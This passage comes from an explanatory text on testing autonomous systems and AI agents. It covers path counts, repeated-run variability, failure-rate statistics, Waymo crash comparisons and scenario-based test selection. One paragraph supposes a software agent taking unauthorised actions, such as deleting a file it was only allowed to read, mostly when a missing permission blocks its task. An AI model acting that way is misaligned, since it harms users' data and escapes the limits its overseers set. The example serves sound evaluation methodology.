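| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 1.02 × 10^107 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 1.82 × 10^157 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 3.13 × 10^184 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

Running the highest number of tests, 10,777, would take about a week at a minute each. The number of plans per goal greatly affects how many tests are needed. The largest of the four trees has 776 actions but only two plans per goal, and it needs 1,585 tests. *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016), an earlier version of the analysis, reported lower figures, from 78 to 4,767. By either calculation, covering every branch is feasible. Failure handling also matters much less here, since disabling it does not significantly reduce the number of tests.

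The comparison with conventional programs also becomes less clear-cut. The BDI agent needs more tests in three of the four cases, but in the smallest of these the difference is only 19 tests (141 for the agent and 122 for the conventional program).

On these figures, the claim that BDI agents are infeasible to test depends on which criterion is used. Winikoff replies that branch coverage is generally considered a minimum, even for ordinary software, and that there are arguments for the stronger criterion when a system is sensitive to its history. An agent's earlier actions change the conditions for its later ones. If the robot has driven to the customer's door and back before it tries the locker, its battery may be too low to reach the locker. A test that runs the locker plan first would cover the same steps with a full battery and miss the problem.

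Faults of this kind exist, and many of the robot bugs that Hutchison and colleagues found depended on the state of the system. Branch coverage could easily miss such bugs. But triggering one does not require one particular path out of trillions, since many paths may lead to the same state. For example, a robot's battery can run low on many different routes.

Winikoff's reply therefore seems to show that branch coverage is too weak for agents, but not that testers need to test every path. Neither he nor Cranefield measured how many faults each criterion would catch. Other criteria fall between the two and require certain combinations of events, but not all of them.

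### What the number of paths leaves out

The number of tests an agent needs depends on how much its past affects its later behaviour. If a sub-goal affects the rest of the run only through whether it succeeded or failed, testers could test each goal separately and replace its sub-goals with stand-ins that succeed or fail on command. For the small tree, this would take 62 tests for each of the five goals that have sub-goals and 6 for each of the other sixteen, or 406 in total. These tests would cover every kind of behaviour found in the 2.5 × 10^13 paths.

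This assumption is rarely quite true. A robot that crossed at the traffic light may be further from the customer's door than one that crossed in a gap in the traffic. Winikoff and Cranefield doubt that testing sub-goals separately can establish much about the complete agent, because it is hard to cover all the situations in which the agent may attempt them. Still, many of the paths they count are probably equivalent for a tester's purposes. Winikoff and Cranefield suggest research into patterns among the paths, but they are not very optimistic that this will make agents testable.

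The count can also be too low, because a path records which parts of the program ran but not the values of the variables. A program that only squares a number has one path, though it can receive any number as input. Similarly, the robot's attempt to cross in a gap is a single action in the tree, whether the nearest car is 40 metres away or 400.

### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model usually has no goal-plan tree whose paths a tester could count. The model composes each action as text, so it can produce a plan that no programmer wrote. It can also repeat an action that has just failed. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that a BDI agent would have infinitely many paths if it did not keep track of the plans it had already tried. For a language-model agent, the number of paths may be finite only because the length of the run is limited, and it is then too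 large to be much use. An agent that makes ten calls, each to one of ten tools, can do so in 10^10 different sequences, not counting differences in the search terms or messages it passes to the tools.

Testers can repeat a task and see how much the agent's behaviour varies. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six models on 19 office-style tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times per model. The models used ten simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On average, ten runs of a task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tools, depending on the model. An earlier study by Mehta and colleagues, which Yagubyan cites, found between 2.0 and 4.2 sequences in ten runs of agents that answered questions by searching.

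This is far less variety than one might expect from the number of possible sequences. But the tasks were short, and even the hard ones took an average of three tool calls. Ten runs are also unlikely to reveal a sequence that the agent follows once in a thousand runs, which may be the one a tester most needs to see.

The agents' inputs to the tools varied more than their choice of tools. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of runs scored an average of 0.87 for their sequence of tools and 0.69 for the inputs. Differences in the inputs were not significantly related to whether the agent completed the task correctly. Many of the traces were therefore different but equivalent. For example, one run might look up "Alice" and another "alice", which makes no difference if the search ignores capital letters.

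Differences in the sequence of tools were more serious. When the sequences were similar from run to run, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they varied more. Part of this relationship comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent used all the tools the task required. An agent that sometimes leaves out a required tool will have both more varied sequences and more errors.

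Longer tasks leave more room for runs to diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real programming problems, averaging about 31 tool calls per run. They found that the text of runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent. The first difference can be as trivial as a word choice, but the agent reads its earlier output before it continues, and the researchers found that small differences led to different strategies.

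These differences affected the results. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in a single attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so more than a third of the problems would produce both successes and failures. The researchers could not remove the variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. In theory this makes the output deterministic, but small rounding differences and the way servers process requests in parallel still cause runs to differ.

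Testers need a rule for when two situations count as the same, so that they can separate the differences that matter from those that don't. *GraphACM* (2026) proposes merging equivalent states from repeated runs into a single graph and comparing the actions that the agent took from each one. The graph shows where runs share a state and where they diverge. The method measures the agent's consistency without using information about whether the runs succeeded, so an agent that makes the same mistake every time would score well.

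## How much does a run of passed tests say about the failure rate?

An agent that makes a certain mistake once in a thousand runs has a 99% chance of passing ten tests in a row, so ten passes barely distinguish it from an agent that never makes the mistake. A longer run of passes is better evidence, and testers can calculate how many they need.

Suppose the delivery robot breaks the eight-second rule with probability p each time it crosses a street, and one crossing has no effect on the next. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, the robot has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, a 37% chance of passing 1,000, and slightly under a 5% chance of passing 2,995.

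A tester who has seen 2,995 passes and no failures can therefore reason that either the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 or the tests produced a result with less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The probability that the rate is that low also depends on how plausible it was before the tests, so it may not be 95%.

For other failure rates, the tester solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is about 3/p. Conversely, n passes without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/n.

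| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed for 95% confidence | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 299 | 5 hours at a minute a run |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 2,995 | 2 days at a minute a run |
| 1 in a million runs | about 3 million | 5.7 years at a minute a run |
| 1 in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours | about 340,000 years |

At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.7. A failure during the tests increases the number of runs needed, but the calculation is still valid if the tester fixed that number in advance and does not change the robot. At 95% confidence, the claim of 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,740 runs with one failure and about 6,300 with two.

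Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out like a tyre. A deterministic program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until somebody corrects the fault. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000) that the uncertainty about when it will fail comes from its use. Nobody knows which untried inputs would cause a failure, or when one of those inputs will next occur.

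### One failure in a billion hours

The last row of the table is a real requirement in civil aviation, where the figure most often quoted is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not unreasonable. With 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it would still leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

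In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a whole ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

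Butler and Finelli's calculations suggest that testers cannot avoid impractically long tests by extrapolating from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove its faults. They used data from an experiment on six programs. One program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

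Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces data on nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in some 5,000 years of running. In the paper's example of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

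Engineers often make hardware more reliable by duplicating parts, but experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that combining programs written by different teams helps much less than it would if their failures were independent. With independent failures, two programs that each failed once in 100,000 runs would fail together only once in 10 billion. In practice, the teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. Two pedestrian detectors from different companies may well both miss a child who is half hidden by a parked van. Testers can't measure how often such joint failures happen without running the combined system for a very long time, so using two programs doesn't remove the need for very long tests.

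Testing is more practical for systems that seldom have to act. By Butler and Finelli's formula, if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days on average to produce a failure at their target rate. They consider this optimistic, partly because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and partly because someone also has to check every answer.

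A less demanding target also reduces the number of tests needed. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. By the 3/p rule, supporting that target at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. Engineers carried out extensive statistical testing on the software, but only after it was licensed.

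### Surviving as long again

The 3/p rule gives a confidence bound. A passenger might prefer to know the probability that the system will get through the next flight. To calculate this, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (a probability distribution for the failure rate before the tests) and updates it with the test results.

They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and describe the prior with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

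((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

An observer who starts with almost no information can set a = 1 and b = 0, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. The probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is then t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of surviving another billion.

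With a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀. Suppose the requirement is a median of a million hours and there is time for only 1,000 hours of testing. Then b has to be 999,000, which means that the observer must have believed in a median of 999,000 hours before any testing, and the tests add only 1,000 hours to it.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that treating all failure rates as equally likely is itself a strong assumption, and that another way of representing ignorance would give somewhat different answers. They argue that no such change can close a gap of several orders of magnitude, which seems right. With their prior, the Bayesian calculation gives a 95% probability to the same claim that the 3/p rule supports with 95% confidence.

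### Driving to safety

Self-driving cars have more published test mileage than any other autonomous system. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Google's fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock asked three questions, using the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States as the benchmark.

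| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show the rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that the rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileages in the first row come from the 3/p rule. Those in the next row are larger because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures counted, and an estimate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. The mileages in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take many more miles to detect, and a death rate 5% below the human rate would take 215 billion.

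Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

The fleets have since grown too large for this assumption to hold. By June 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. The company publishes how far its crashes are below a human benchmark for the same areas, both as a percentage and as a number of crashes. The counts below are calculated from those two figures and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

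| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even for the serious crashes, of which Waymo has had only about three, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99% if the benchmark is right.

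The human benchmark is more doubtful. Waymo must report even very minor contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. It does not adjust the figures for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

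Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent check using another method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised cars from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

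Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are subjective, and the mileage data still came from Waymo because no other company publishes enough. The results also varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but the results depend heavily on what researchers count and which human drivers they compare Waymo with.

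Both studies nevertheless support the same conclusion. Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to show fairly convincingly that, on the streets where they operate, they have been in far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver would have been. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of the IIHS more cautiously called the cars safer "on a limited scale".

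Waymo's data do not yet show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Its summary counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it does not provide a death rate. At the national human rate, about three people would have died in crashes over 271.3 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 5.2% chance of no deaths. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for their study period, but Waymo had driven only about 50 million driverless miles by then. Zero deaths over that distance is compatible with a rate of 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

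Rarer kinds of crash are also hard to assess. Waymo's cars have had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant. The data can't show how Waymo compares on freeways, which the benchmark excludes, or in snow, because none of the cities gets much. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The figures also don't compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

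Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before release, and their conclusion on that question still holds. Waymo collected nearly all of this evidence while carrying passengers in traffic, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough. It bases that decision on a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, and uses the crash statistics to check it later.

### Starting with some justified confidence

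These calculations include little or nothing of what engineers know about a system before they test it. Someone who has read the robot's crossing logic and seen a model checker verify it has better grounds for trusting it than 3,000 passes alone. But those grounds are hard to express as a prior. An engineer may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that this logic has no faults" but will struggle to justify a full probability distribution over possible failure rates.

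Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a method for this situation called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, and the method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Suppose the engineer has a probability θ that the crossing logic is perfect, and wants to be 95% sure that its failure rate is no worse than p. In the least favourable case, all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, belongs to a failure rate just above p, because logic that is only slightly too unreliable is the most likely to slip through the tests. After n passes, the probability that the logic is acceptable is then

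θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

With p at 1 in 1,000, this gives the following results.

| Initial probability that the logic is perfect | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,140 |
| 50% | about 2,940 |
| 80% | about 1,560 |
| 90% | about 750 |

An engineer who is 90% sure before testing that the system is perfect needs a quarter of the tests that the 3/p rule requires, but one who is 10% sure needs considerably more than the rule requires. A single failure disproves perfection, and the confident engineer's advantage disappears.

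No car can be perfect in this sense, since another driver may hit it however well it drives. But a developer might be 90% sure that its cars are involved in deaths at no more than a tenth of the rate for human drivers. The same reasoning then reduces Kalra and Paddock's 275 million failure-free miles to about 76 million. If the developer is only 50% sure, it needs about 300 million.

The dispute is therefore about where the 90% comes from. A developer could point to earlier projects that used the same methods and succeeded. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for someone with no other information, the probability that the next project will succeed after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row give about 92%, but few organisations can show that ten similar systems all met an extreme requirement, and it is hard to say what makes two programs similar.

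Even a proof, which seems to be stronger evidence, can contain an error or describe the environment wrongly. To turn it into a probability, one would need to know how often proofs have been misleading. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody collects this information. They also found no agreement on what following a safety standard's recommended practices implies about the reliability of the result. In their view, good practice is evidence that a system may have no faults at all, but it does not support a particular failure rate such as 10^-9. Conservative Bayesian inference can directly use evidence that a system may have no faults.

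Some practitioners reject probabilities for design faults because they think the numbers invite self-deception. Others have used the 1993 argument to defend certifying aviation software without a demonstrated failure rate, arguing that nobody could demonstrate one. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They think it is useful for a probabilistic argument to show that there is little basis for confidence in a system before it enters service, because deploying it then becomes an open choice about acceptable risk. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although other authors often credit them with one.

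Their position seems the most defensible, but it is of limited help to developers of learned components. An engineer can inspect the crossing logic and give reasons for a figure of 90%. The pedestrian detector can't be inspected in a comparable way, so confidence has to come mostly from how it and its predecessors have performed, which is testing again. The developer must not count the same results in both the prior and the update.

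### Agents that pass only some of the time

When a system is nondeterministic, passing a test once does not show that it will pass the same test again. An agent that completes a task nine times out of ten will probably pass on the first try, but its chance of completing the task eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. In general, an agent that succeeds with probability s has a probability s^k of succeeding k times in a row.

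A tester needs 29 passes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at a task at least 90% of the time. With ten passes, the number of runs per task in Yagubyan's study, a tester can show with the same confidence only that the agent fails less than about 26% of the time.

The formula holds for repeated attempts at one task, but it gives badly wrong results if a tester applies it to an average over many tasks. The coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues studied solved 34.4% of its problems in a single attempt. The formula gives 0.344^5, or about 0.5%, as the share it would solve five times out of five, but the agent would solve 15.5%. The formula's figure is too low because the agent almost always solves some problems and cannot solve others, so 34.4% is not its success rate on either kind.

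The same problem arises when testers count rare misbehaviour. Suppose they run a software agent 122 times, and in ten runs it takes an unauthorised action, such as deleting a file it was only supposed to read. The observed rate is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to about 15%. If the true rate were 4%, the chance of ten or more such runs would be about 2.5%. The chance of ten or fewer would be about the same if the true rate were 15%. If all 122 runs had been clean, the testers could have claimed a rate below about 2.4%. A company that used the agent 1,000 times a day could still see more than 20 unauthorised actions a day.

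These intervals assume that all 122 runs have the same underlying rate. Suppose instead that half were routine tasks, that an obstacle such as a missing permission kept the agent from finishing the other half, and that all ten incidents occurred in the obstructed runs. The agent then took unauthorised actions in 16% of the obstructed runs and none of the routine ones. If one task in 20 meets an obstacle in real use, the overall rate would be nearer 0.8% than 8.2%. It would be far higher for a user whose tasks often meet obstacles. Testers can avoid misleading users by reporting the rate for each kind of task, although each estimate will be less precise because it comes from fewer runs. Sixty-one runs without an incident, for instance, support only a claim that the rate is below 4.8%.

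### What the calculation assumes

All these results depend on the system staying the same. Simon Burton, then a director of vehicle safety at Bosch, used German crash statistics to calculate that a car would need to drive 11.6 million kilometres without a collision to show that it averages at least 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), he adds that the developers would have to start again after every change. Littlewood likewise recommends treating a corrected program as a new one, because the correction may have introduced a worse fault. Waymo's 271.3 million miles span several years of development, so they are better evidence of the company's past record than of how its next software release will perform.

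The runs also have to be independent. If testers send the robot across the same empty street 3,000 times, what they learn applies mostly to that street. Likewise, if 122 runs of a software agent cover only ten tasks, and the agent behaves much the same way each time it repeats a task, the testers have closer to ten observations than 122. Ten observations without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 26%, compared with 2.4% for 122.

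The result also depends on the oracle, which decides whether each run passed. If it misses half of all failures at random, 3,000 recorded passes support a failure rate below 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, and testers can compensate by doubling the number of runs. But if it misses one kind of failure every time, more runs won't help. This happens, for example, when the oracle relies on the robot's own sensors and they miss a car. By 2011, computers were fast enough to simulate very long tests, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that doubts about the oracle and the test equipment then mattered more than the number of runs.

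Finally, the tests have to follow the operational profile. Suppose the robot never fails on dry roads but sets off too early in 1 in 100 crossings when it rains. Three thousand passes in dry weather would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but in a city where it rains a third of the time, the actual rate would be about 1 in 300. Testers can include more of the dangerous situations if they correct for this afterwards.

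## How do testers decide which situations to test?

To include more of the dangerous situations, testers have to think of them and then decide how many they have the resources to test. Too few tests miss faults, but running a large number can waste effort because many turn out to be effectively the same. For example, a tool called DoppelTest generated 330 driving scenarios, 52 of which ended in an accident. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with differences in objects that had no bearing on how the car should drive.

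Nobody can list every relevant situation in an open environment. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) take the modest example of a valet-parking robot and ask whether it will notice a pet asleep under a parked car, and what it will do if someone chases it, yelling. Developers can test both situations once somebody has thought of them, but the robot will also meet conditions that nobody had thought of when it was built. Song and colleagues mention a man who made Google Maps show a traffic jam by pulling 99 mobile phones along in a child's cart, which a tester would have been unlikely to list.

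Every method of choosing tests therefore relies on an assumption about the situations it leaves out.

### Treating similar inputs alike

The oldest method is partitioning, in which testers group the inputs into classes, as in the freight-train example, and try one or two from each. This assumes that the system treats all the inputs in a class alike, and physics sometimes justifies that assumption. If a car can stop in front of an obstacle from 15 metres per second, it should also be able to stop from 10. Li and colleagues show that when braking and acceleration vary with speed in this regular way, tests at a few starting speeds can stand in for tests at all the speeds between them.

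Tests of learned components give weaker grounds for predicting how they will behave in untested situations. In one simulated test, a driving system called LMDrive merged in front of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind it, 45 metres from the merge point, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second car should have made no difference to whether it was safe to go first. Some driving systems passed a test and then failed it after the researchers rotated the whole layout on the map without changing any distance or speed.

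### Covering the code

With code coverage criteria, testers use the program itself to decide what to test, instead of guessing at classes. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter than covering every instruction or every branch, because the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The aviation guideline DO-178C requires it for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

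Suppose the robot may set off only if the gap in traffic is long enough, the far kerb is clear and the battery is charged. A programmer mistakenly writes code that requires a long enough gap and either a clear kerb *or* a charged battery. One test with all three conditions true and one with all three false will satisfy branch coverage, and the robot behaves correctly in both.

MC/DC exposes the mistake. In this faulty code, the state of the kerb makes no difference while the battery is charged, so the tester has to try a clear kerb with a flat battery to show the kerb's effect. The robot then sets off when it should have waited, and the test fails.

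MC/DC also requires relatively few tests. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so 20 conditions might take 21 tests, whereas testing every combination would take about a million. The choice of criterion can matter even more for a whole program, as the counts for BDI agents showed.

All these criteria assume that running code gives its faults a fair chance to show. The evidence for this is mixed. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, made many test suites for several large Java programs and checked how many small, deliberately inserted faults each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage caught more, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage did not predict fault-finding any better. The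 result is not conclusive, because inserted faults are a stand-in for real ones, but it suggests that coverage is more useful for finding untested code than as a target. For example, tests that never run the emergency stop can't reveal a fault in it.

A neural network has hardly any branches to cover, so in *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. This is only loosely analogous to branch coverage, because a neuron need not correspond to a particular case the way a branch written by a programmer does.

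Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated tests designed to raise neuron coverage and found that these tests tended to reveal fewer defects and look less natural. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended another critical study. They confirmed that methods guided by coverage were less effective at uncovering defects than methods that use the network's gradients, which indicate how to change an input to alter the output. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed measuring the pattern of outputs across whole layers. That may work better, but a high neuron coverage score is poor evidence that testers have examined a pedestrian detector thoroughly.

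### Combining parameters

Testers can also describe situations by parameters such as the weather, the light and the speed of the nearest car. Ten parameters with five values each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. At a minute each, testing them all would take more than 18 years.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for each small group of parameters, such as each pair. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. The actual minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 tests can cover all pairs for at most six such parameters, but a few dozen tests are enough.

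These tests will include rain with darkness, and darkness with a parked van. They may not include rain, darkness and a parked van together, since 25 tests can contain at most 25 of the 125 combinations of values for any three parameters. This matters only for faults that take three or more parameters to trigger. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined fault reports from several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser. Most of the faults took only one or two parameters to trigger, and none took more than six.

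| Combinations covered | Fewest possible tests | Time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Every two parameters | 25 | 25 minutes |
| Every three parameters | 125 | About 2 hours |
| Every six parameters | 15,625 | About 11 days |
| All ten parameters | 9,765,625 | About 18.6 years |

Actual test suites will be larger than the figures for two, three and six parameters, which are lower bounds. The method still saves a lot of work if faults in autonomous systems resemble those that Kuhn and colleagues studied. That resemblance is plausible for the crossing logic but doubtful for a pedestrian detector, which may fail on only some of the many possible images that show rain, darkness and a parked van.

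The method also depends on testers listing the right parameters and values. For example, if they don't think to include the pedestrian's height, none of the combinations will include a child.

### Scenarios and the operating domain

Scenario-based testing uses situations that a driver would recognise, such as merging from a side road. Developers first declare an operating domain (often called an operational design domain), the conditions in which they intend the system to work. For the delivery robot, these might be streets with a 50 km/h speed limit, in daylight and without snow. Testers then choose scenarios within that domain.

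A scenario has a static part, such as the road layout and signs, and a dynamic part, which describes how everything moves. Testers who choose routes at random can miss some static features. The ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts in total, so a car on random routes will seldom reach one. Testers can instead take layouts from maps, accident reports or recordings of real traffic, assuming that these records contain the layouts that matter. They can also derive layouts from a model of how roads fit together, assuming that the model is complete.

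The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Testers can build a test for a known hazardous scenario, but they have to discover the unknown ones, for instance through long drives in varied traffic. Each discovery adds to the known group. Developers need to show that the remaining risk from both groups is acceptably low. Declaring a narrower domain, such as quiet streets in daylight, helps, but unexpected situations can still occur within it, such as a pet sleeping under the car.

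Many valid scenarios reveal little about the car under test. Li and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a merge at the same constant speed, where a collision can occur only if both are within five metres of the merge point at the same time. If their distances from it differ by more than ten metres, they will miss each other even if the car under test ignores the other one, so passing is not evidence that it can avoid a collision. The researchers recommend setting up tests so that the car fails unless it changes its speed.

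Other scenarios are too hard for any driver. Li and colleagues cite a test method that placed other vehicles at random and drove them at constant speed. It produced 1,109 accidents, and the other vehicles were at fault in all of them. They were also at fault in 10 of the 31 accidents that DriveFuzz generated. Testers who counted such accidents as failures would be blaming the system for situations that its developers never claimed it could handle.

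*An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of controlling simulated pedestrians in tests of an autonomous car. The car drove at 9 metres per second past pedestrians who could step into the road. It could not have stopped for anyone less than 12 metres ahead, so the researchers counted a test as useful only if a pedestrian stepped out between 12 and 21 metres ahead. Some pedestrians moved at random, while others were belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents that watched the car and chose when to cross. The BDI agents produced twice as many useful tests as the random pedestrians. Because the simulated car never braked or steered, the experiment measured how often useful tests occurred but could not show how many faults they would find.

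### Passing hard cases and failing easy ones

Many testers concentrate on difficult situations because these are the most likely to expose a fault. They assume that a system that passes a hard case will also pass the easier ones. Li and colleagues call a driving system rational if this assumption is true of it. They checked eight openly available systems in four types of scenario: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing a junction with yield signs and crossing one with traffic lights. In each, the car had to deal with a vehicle arriving from another road or lane and a stationary vehicle beyond the point where the two moving vehicles' paths met.

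To rank the cases by difficulty, the researchers calculated which ones the car could pass. Suppose it is 14 metres from the junction and moving at 5 metres per second. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it will arrive two seconds later at 9 metres per second. If it can brake at 4.5 metres per second squared, it then needs 9 metres to stop. Another vehicle travelling at a speed limit of 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in those two seconds. So the car can safely go first only if the other vehicle is at least 30 metres from the junction and the stationary one at least 9 metres beyond it. (This treats the vehicles as points.)

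The hardest case in which the car can go first has exactly these distances. Moving either vehicle further away makes the case easier, because every safe way of driving in the harder case is still safe. If the arriving vehicle is more than 42 metres away, the car can cross ahead of it without changing speed, and the case no longer tests much. The real limits are hard to calculate exactly, so the researchers tested a range of distances around them.

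For each system, the table gives the share of test cases in which the system failed a safety requirement after passing a harder case, in the type of scenario where that share was highest.

| Driving system | Design | Unsafe in an easier case |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Separate modules | 3.9% |
| Autoware | Separate modules | None reported |
| Carla | Separate modules | None reported |
| LGSVL | Separate modules | None reported |
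| InterFuser | End-to-end AI | 3.8% |
| MILE | End-to-end AI | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end AI | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end AI | 4.9% |

Five of the eight were therefore not rational. Apollo also waited in 12.7% of the merging cases even though it had enough room to go.

In most failures, the car made a more ordinary mistake and misjudged whether it could get through before the arriving vehicle. All eight systems made this mistake, and Transfuser made it in 71.5% of its cases at junctions with yield signs. The three systems without irrational failures also drove poorly. LGSVL failed at traffic lights from every starting state the researchers tried, so it could not show the irrational pattern of passing a hard case and failing an easy one there.

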